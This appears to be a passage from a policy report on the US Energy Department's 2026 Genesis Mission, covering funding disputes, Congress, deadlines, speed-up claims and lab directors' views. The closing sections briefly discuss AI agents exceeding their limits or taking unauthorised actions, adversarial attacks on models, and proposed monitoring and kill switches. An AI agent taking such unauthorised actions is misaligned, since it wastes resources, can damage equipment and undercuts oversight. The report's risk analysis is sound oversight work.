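On the same day as the awards, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) states that more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. NASA was among the agencies that joined that day, according to *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery* (Taveau, 2026).

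The $5 billion is the total that many agencies plan to contribute from budgets that Congress approves. It counts datasets and facilities as well as grants, which makes it hard to compare with an ordinary research budget. DOE chose its 278 projects through its own, much smaller competition. Some coverage combined the two, including *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), which described the $5 billion as going to research "across 278 projects", an average of about $18 million each.

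### The dispute over research money

Scientists began to worry about harm to other research almost as soon as the mission started. In late 2025 DOE created separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum technology. Cho, a reporter for *Science*, reported concern that DOE would form them by taking parts of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences.

In April 2026 the administration requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2027, a cut of 13%. The Association of American Universities calculated that the office's main research programmes would lose $890 million, or 34%. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half its budget, and much of what remained would focus on AI and Genesis.

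The administration also asked for $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office, which was to coordinate Genesis and pay for the three AI supercomputers. This money would come from unspent funds for hydrogen projects under a Biden-era infrastructure law. The House Science Committee reported that, with this money included, the total request for all the offices under Gil was $8.38 billion, slightly more than in 2026. Spending on science could therefore appear to rise even as most research programmes shrank.

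At a House hearing on 10 June, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, accused DOE of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Wright replied that the mission did not take money from the Office of Science's programmes, because its AI tools would help every field (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). When another Democrat asked about the environmental cuts, Wright said that Genesis would greatly improve hurricane tracking. That is possible, but the same budget request would have closed a major facility for measuring the atmosphere, and AI models need measurements to learn from.

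Foster and Wright were partly answering different questions, since Foster was asking where the money came from and Wright was describing who would benefit. The evidence favours Foster on the source of the money. IFP found that most of the funding for the first awards and the spring competition came from DOE's regular annual budget, including work that the Office of Science already supported, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds. However, "tax" is an overstatement in some cases, because a particle physicist who wins a Genesis grant is still doing particle physics. The researchers who lose out are those who have little use for AI in their work, or who applied and did not win.

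In an interview with the American Institute of Physics that Zhang published on 20 November, Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds. He acknowledged in Wilkinson's article three days later that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He wants Congress to increase research spending and to write the mission into law with bipartisan support, so that it can outlast the administration.

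Others have supported the mission but criticised the wider budget. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told Tech Policy Press that the $293 million competition was a good idea, but worried that the administration also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by 55%. The proposed cut, about $4.8 billion a year, is more than 16 times the competition's funding.

### Where Congress stood in December

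Congress supported the idea of Genesis more readily than the administration's plan to pay for it. The House Appropriations Committee left the $1.2 billion out of its bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The committee proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, more than in 2026, and restored most of the money for biological and environmental research. Villafranca (2026) noted in *FY2027 Appropriations Update* that the committee also asked DOE for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs. Its Republican chair, Tom Cole, still presented the bill as support for Genesis.

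The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own draft on 12 November. Wilkinson reported that it would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. The draft also rejected the $1.2 billion request. In early December the House and Senate still had to agree on a final bill. DOE and the laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December.

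### Did DOE meet the order's deadlines?

The early deadlines did not require DOE to publish anything, but it published its list of challenges. Its slides from late March list many of the computers and data facilities available to the mission, covering much of what the order required DOE to identify by 22 February. The review of robotic laboratories was due in July, and in October DOE announced $30 million over three years for four robotics test sites, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

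The most important deadline, for demonstrating the Platform on at least one challenge, was 21 August. Earlier in the year, FedScoop reported that DOE planned to show a minimum viable product but had not chosen a format. DOE then scheduled a demonstration for the July summit, a month before the deadline. Wilkinson lists the unveiling of the Platform among the mission's first-year achievements.

DOE probably met the deadline as written, since the order required only an attempt. There is less evidence that the Platform had helped solve a challenge. When DOE announced the July awards, it said the teams were about to "begin developing and demonstrating" AI-enabled ways of working, and promised them access to the Platform for this work. Gil told Wilkinson in November that preparing existing datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

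The first annual report was due to the President on 24 November 2026. The order does not require publication, so it is unclear whether the Secretary delivered it on time. DOE was still working out how to measure its main goal, doubling research productivity. Asked in June how the department would know whether it had met that goal, Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether $1 trillion of spending produced what would once have cost $2 trillion. In October DOE started a programme in metascience, the study of how research works, to help reach the goal.

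## What officials, directors and critics said about AI's promise and risks

Darío Gil's public case for the mission rests mostly on speed. In 2026 he told the trade magazine POWER that AI models in fusion research make predictions thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than conventional simulations, and that an AI model of the power grid does one kind of calculation 100 times faster (Larson, *The Genesis Mission*).

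### What the speed-ups measure

The fusion figure describes surrogate models. Physicists have spent decades writing simulation codes that closely match experiments, but a detailed run can take days, weeks or months. A surrogate is a neural network trained on the results of many such runs to estimate the answer for new settings without solving the underlying equations. The speed-up compares one prediction with one simulation, and leaves out the time needed to produce the training data and to check surprising predictions against a full simulation or an experiment. Surrogates also tend to be least reliable for designs unlike those in their training data, which may be the ones engineers most want to explore.

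The grid figure comes from Grid FM, a model that Brookhaven is building to calculate how power flows through a network. Gil described a study of the Texas grid with more than 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 contingencies and ten daily patterns of demand in five-minute steps. These multiply to about 11.5 billion calculations, close to the 10 billion he cited. He said conventional methods would take 20 years and the team expected Grid FM to take two months. That is consistent with a speed-up of roughly 100 times, but the two-month figure is a forecast. The 20-year estimate also depends on the number of computers used, because most of these calculations can run at the same time.

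Neither figure means that research as a whole goes 100 or 10,000 times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 40 of them spent on simulation. If AI makes the simulations 100 times faster, the project takes 60.4 weeks. If it makes them 10,000 times faster, the project still takes just over 60 weeks, so the overall speed-up is about 1.7 times in both cases. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. When a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Faster simulation alone can double a project's pace only if simulation takes up more than half of the project's original time.

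Fermilab says AI will cut the time it takes to design specialised microchips "from months to minutes", but engineers will still have to manufacture and test the chips.

But speed can also change what researchers attempt. An engineer who can test a reactor design in minutes may compare thousands and find a better one. The mission is also working on delays outside simulation. Grid operators told DOE that 80% to 90% of developers' applications to connect to the grid are deficient, and the department is building AI agents to help applicants find errors before submitting. Gil said this could let connection studies begin up to a year sooner.

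### The "internet of science" and other tests of success

Gil likes to call the Platform "an internet of science". He used the phrase at the American Enterprise Institute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, and in his November interview with Zhang. He told POWER that linking a few computers with a new protocol in the 1970s would have sounded unimportant to most people, yet it became the internet. Genesis would similarly connect instruments, laboratories and universities, with AI helping to run the system.

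The comparison with the internet fits the American Science Cloud, which gives separate machines a common interface. It fits the Platform's access rules less well. The internet grew quickly because almost any network could join by adopting the protocol, but the order requires DOE to vet every Platform user.

When asked how he would know the mission had succeeded, Gil pointed to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers had determined about 200,000 protein structures over 50 years, and AlphaFold used them to predict some 200 million more. Gil wants 50 to 100 comparable breakthroughs across the sciences within three to five years. That is a very high bar, because AlphaFold's developers had an unusually large and consistent set of experimental results to train it on, and few fields have anything similar. Its 200 million structures are also predictions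 of varying confidence, so they are not equivalent to the 200,000 that scientists measured.

Some of his other goals are easier to check. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that in March Gil promised quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. It will be harder to tell how much Genesis contributed, because companies are pursuing fusion and quantum computing with their own money.

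### How to measure doubled productivity

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supports the mission, asked Chris Wright on 10 June 2026 how DOE would measure its promise to double research productivity. Zhang reported that Wright called the goal "a reasonable estimate of what could be achievable". Wright suggested two measures, but neither would show whether productivity had doubled.

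DOE's laboratories contribute to drug discovery, but drug companies and other agencies do most of the work, so DOE could not claim all the credit if it sped up. Clinical trials also take up much of the time between a promising molecule and an approved drug, and a faster search for molecules would not shorten them.

Wright's other measure, getting $2 trillion worth of research for $1 trillion, restates the goal but gives no way to measure it, because someone would still have to put a price on discoveries. The country spends roughly $1 trillion on research each year. Gil noted in Scientific American's *Darío Gil* that private companies account for two-thirds of that spending. DOE does not control how those companies work.

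Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advised applicants to the funding call that DOE wanted each team to provide a "concrete evaluation" of whether AI could do things that traditional methods could not. DOE would learn more from collecting the results of those evaluations, including the failures, and comparing similar projects with and without AI than from national spending totals. It would also need a record of how the work went before Genesis because, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the challenges grew largely out of existing laboratory projects.

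Independent experts could help judge the results, but DOE has had fewer formal ways to consult them since it merged the Office of Science's six specialist advisory committees into one. When Representative Bill Foster raised this at the June hearing, Wright said the department was probably hearing more views on fusion than before, from its own scientists, universities and companies. Foster replied that DOE still seemed to be announcing projects "without the independent set of eyes". Informal advice may well improve decisions, but it doesn't produce a public assessment that others can check.

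### What DOE means by "Super Intelligence"

By October 2026 DOE was describing its work as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The term came from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. The order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the government's letters, websites and reports, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so it would include a simple program that predicts faults in a particle accelerator.

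AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The Department of Energy (DOE) is not claiming to have built one. Myshatyn (2026) called the Platform an "AI-driven discovery system" in *Genesis Mission*, a set of slides from May. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in DOE's October announcement still used "AI".

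The renaming makes debates about risk harder to follow. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, presumably meaning powerful AI. Under the government's definition, his proposal would ban every AI model in the mission.

### What the directors said

The directors' first statements endorsed the mission. In a quotation that Los Alamos added to the Department of Energy (DOE) launch announcement, its director, Thom Mason, said that the laboratory had the staff, computers and data to support the mission. John Wagner, who chaired the National Laboratory Directors' Council, said that Genesis would let scientists "work at the speed of innovation". Norbert Holtkamp, Fermilab's director, later called it a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" and said that AI could also improve his laboratory's operations. None of them mentioned a risk, which is normal for statements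 of this kind. Directors also have good reason to be tactful, because DOE funds their laboratories and has a say in who runs them.

Kim Budil of Livermore has said more about the difficulties. In Scientific American's *Kim Budil*, she asked how laboratories could work with AI companies as peers while making sure the public benefits and someone understands and manages the risks. She suggested that the laboratories might not be able to wait for new rules and would have to set up the arrangements themselves.

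She and Mason went into more detail at an OpenAI event, in a conversation the company posted on 26 June as *Building the Future of AI* (2026). Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, and Don Haynes, one of the leaders of its challenges team, asked the questions. They discussed "AI overhang", the gap between what the best AI models can do and how much of that ability institutions use. Both directors agreed that laboratories should adopt AI faster, which OpenAI had an obvious interest in hearing.

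Budil said her institution was changing very fast but "still too slow". As an example, she said Livermore buys machines for classified work, removes the parts that communicate with other devices, and then cannot get the data out. She also said decades of training people to be cautious had left a culture poorly suited to the current pace.

Mason described AI as a natural extension of computing, and argued that small advantages compound because discoveries lead to better tools, which lead to further discoveries. An advantage of 2% a year grows to about 49% over 20 years. He compared this with the Cold War, when nuclear deterrence gave the United States and its allies time to pull ahead of the Soviet Union technologically. His argument depends on AI raising the rate of progress year after year, because a single large gain in simulation speed would not compound.

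Mason also worried about training. He said that AI tools are extremely useful to people who already know their subject, but that students learn physics by solving problems, and AI can now solve the ones in a doctoral qualifying exam. Gil agrees that expertise remains essential, and has advised young scientists to ignore predictions that AI will make it obsolete. The Department of Energy plans to help train 100,000 people, but that leaves open how they will learn to do work that the software can do for them.

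The directors' most pointed criticism concerned government rules. Budil said that laboratories spend too much effort on conflicts of interest and on who gets what from partnerships, which she called "just dumb in this environment". She wants people to move more freely between laboratories and AI companies. Rules written for suppliers may suit joint research badly, but they also help stop a company from influencing decisions about its own products, which matters more when the laboratories depend on its models. One of the directors also complained of too much "top-down engineering" of how the government spends each dollar.

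### Agents that exceed their limits and models that rivals copy

Lawmakers raised both dangers at the December 2025 hearing, FedScoop reported. Gil promised to do "a tremendous amount to protect what we're creating", but said that the country's success depended on its ability to "run faster" and that the one failure he feared was moving too slowly.

Developing models quickly partly protects against copying, because a stolen model loses value as its owner develops better ones. It does not help with models whose knowledge stays dangerous, such as one that can assist in designing a weapon. Gil said that the laboratories would treat some models as classified and that others would be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. DOE could not recall the open-weight models after releasing them.

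Moving faster does not address the worry about AI agents, and it could leave less time to test them. At the same hearing, Gil described software that reserves time on a supercomputer, analyses the results and then starts an experiment. An error in such a system could waste scarce computing time or damage equipment. The order includes safeguards for security and access but does not require anyone to test how a model behaves.

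Mason and Budil gave a fuller argument for speed in June. Budil expected it to become harder to spot a rival's new technology in time. Mason agreed, because AI could let researchers skip some of the work that used to reveal what they were developing. He concluded that the best way to learn what others might do was to use AI as aggressively as possible. But a rival could reason the same way, which would leave both countries less time for caution. Budil put more emphasis on resilience, pointing to Livermore's work on treatments for engineered diseases, since an attack is less attractive if the target can respond within days or weeks.

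### AI in nuclear weapons work

Seven of the 26 challenges focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. They involve using AI to:

- detect and respond to possible nuclear or radiological attacks;
- trace the origin of radioactive material after an incident;
- find signs of nuclear smuggling in satellite images and other data;
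- search decades of weapons tests and experiments, some still on paper or film;
- schedule and steer experiments that study how weapons behave;
- plan safety and remove "red tape" at hazardous production sites;
- speed up the handover from weapon designers to manufacturers.

None of the Genesis plans gives AI control over a nuclear launch. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, said that nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants that. He described possible uses ranging from launch control to checking the grammar of a policy memo, and according to the article, the Genesis plans fall in between. Lin regards AI as the next stage in a long history of computing for weapons. His main warning was about people who treat AI as "an oracle", especially when they are assessing a possible attack. Officials might then have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is false.

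The safety-planning challenge also needs care. Some paperwork at a weapons plant is surely unnecessary, but a model trained mainly on past operations will have few examples of serious accidents and may give too little weight to the precautions that prevent them.

Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, thinks DOE is a sensible home for the mission because it has the computers and the expertise. He worries that faster science will also speed up dangerous discoveries, for example in synthetic biology, and wants DOE to spend some of the mission's resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity. At the OpenAI event, one of the directors said the weapons laboratories could help by studying how people might misuse AI, but accepted that some bad outcomes felt inevitable because so many models are outside responsible control.

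The laboratories are already using agents on related problems. A screen at the same event showed URSA, a Los Alamos system, trying to improve the design of an explosive charge by surveying earlier research, proposing designs and testing them with fast surrogate models. One of the directors said that staff on high-consequence missions could no longer adopt AI at their own pace. That is a significant policy change for a weapons laboratory, where the same director acknowledged that the work "has to be right".

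### Privacy and energy

Most of the mission's data describe plasmas, particles and materials, so privacy is a narrower concern than with consumer chatbots. The main exception is probably the search for nuclear smuggling, which combines satellite images with government and public data that may include information about individuals. The order requires users to follow privacy law, and Livermore says it is working to keep data from unauthorized people. Neither safeguard covers what a model may reveal after training on the data.

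Gil told POWER that DOE's supercomputers once used 30 to 50 megawatts, while companies now plan AI data centres of up to 10 gigawatts. The mission will add to this demand for electricity. Argonne's planned cluster of 100,000 AI chips will probably need well over 100 megawatts, since each chip draws more than a kilowatt once cooling and networking are included.

He proposed using the existing grid better, building more power plants, including nuclear ones, and making AI hardware more efficient. He noted that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Fusion is the weakest part of this plan in the short term because Gil expects commercially viable fusion plants only in the 2030s, while Argonne's cluster is due in 2027.

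He also said at an Amazon Web Services event in June that the industry "has not done a wonderful job telling the AI story", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. Useful results may well improve AI's reputation, but better publicity will not reduce the costs behind objections to its electricity use.

### Unreliable results and the laboratories' safety work

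Lori Diachin, a senior computing manager at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that "you can't necessarily trust what's coming out of an AI model" and that a human must take final responsibility, according to the laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*. Gil made a similar point on the Big Ideas Lab podcast, describing the mission as "science first, and not AI first".

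One of the directors at the OpenAI event explained why AI makes checking more important. Weapons scientists have always compared their simulations with experiments and historical data. They can trace a conventional simulation's result back to the physics in the code, but they understand much less about how an AI model produces its results, so they depend more on experiments to check them. The need for testing also limits the gains from faster predictions. A surrogate model can produce thousands of promising designs in a day, but a laboratory may have the staff and equipment to test only a few.

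Some of the mission's safety work, including that of ModCon's evaluation and security teams, directly addresses this problem. Fermilab researchers plan to apply methods for measuring uncertainty to a model trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes agents that the lab's scientists have built to set up, run and repair supercomputer programs, with experts guiding the agents and checking the results. Before Genesis began, Los Alamos had developed ways to detect and resist adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a model's input to make it fail.

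Most of this work tests whether a model's answers are right or whether an attacker can corrupt them, but an agent can give correct answers and still take an unauthorised action. The mission has come closest to addressing this risk with the working meeting's proposal for spending caps, independent monitoring and kill switches, which the laboratories don't have to adopt.
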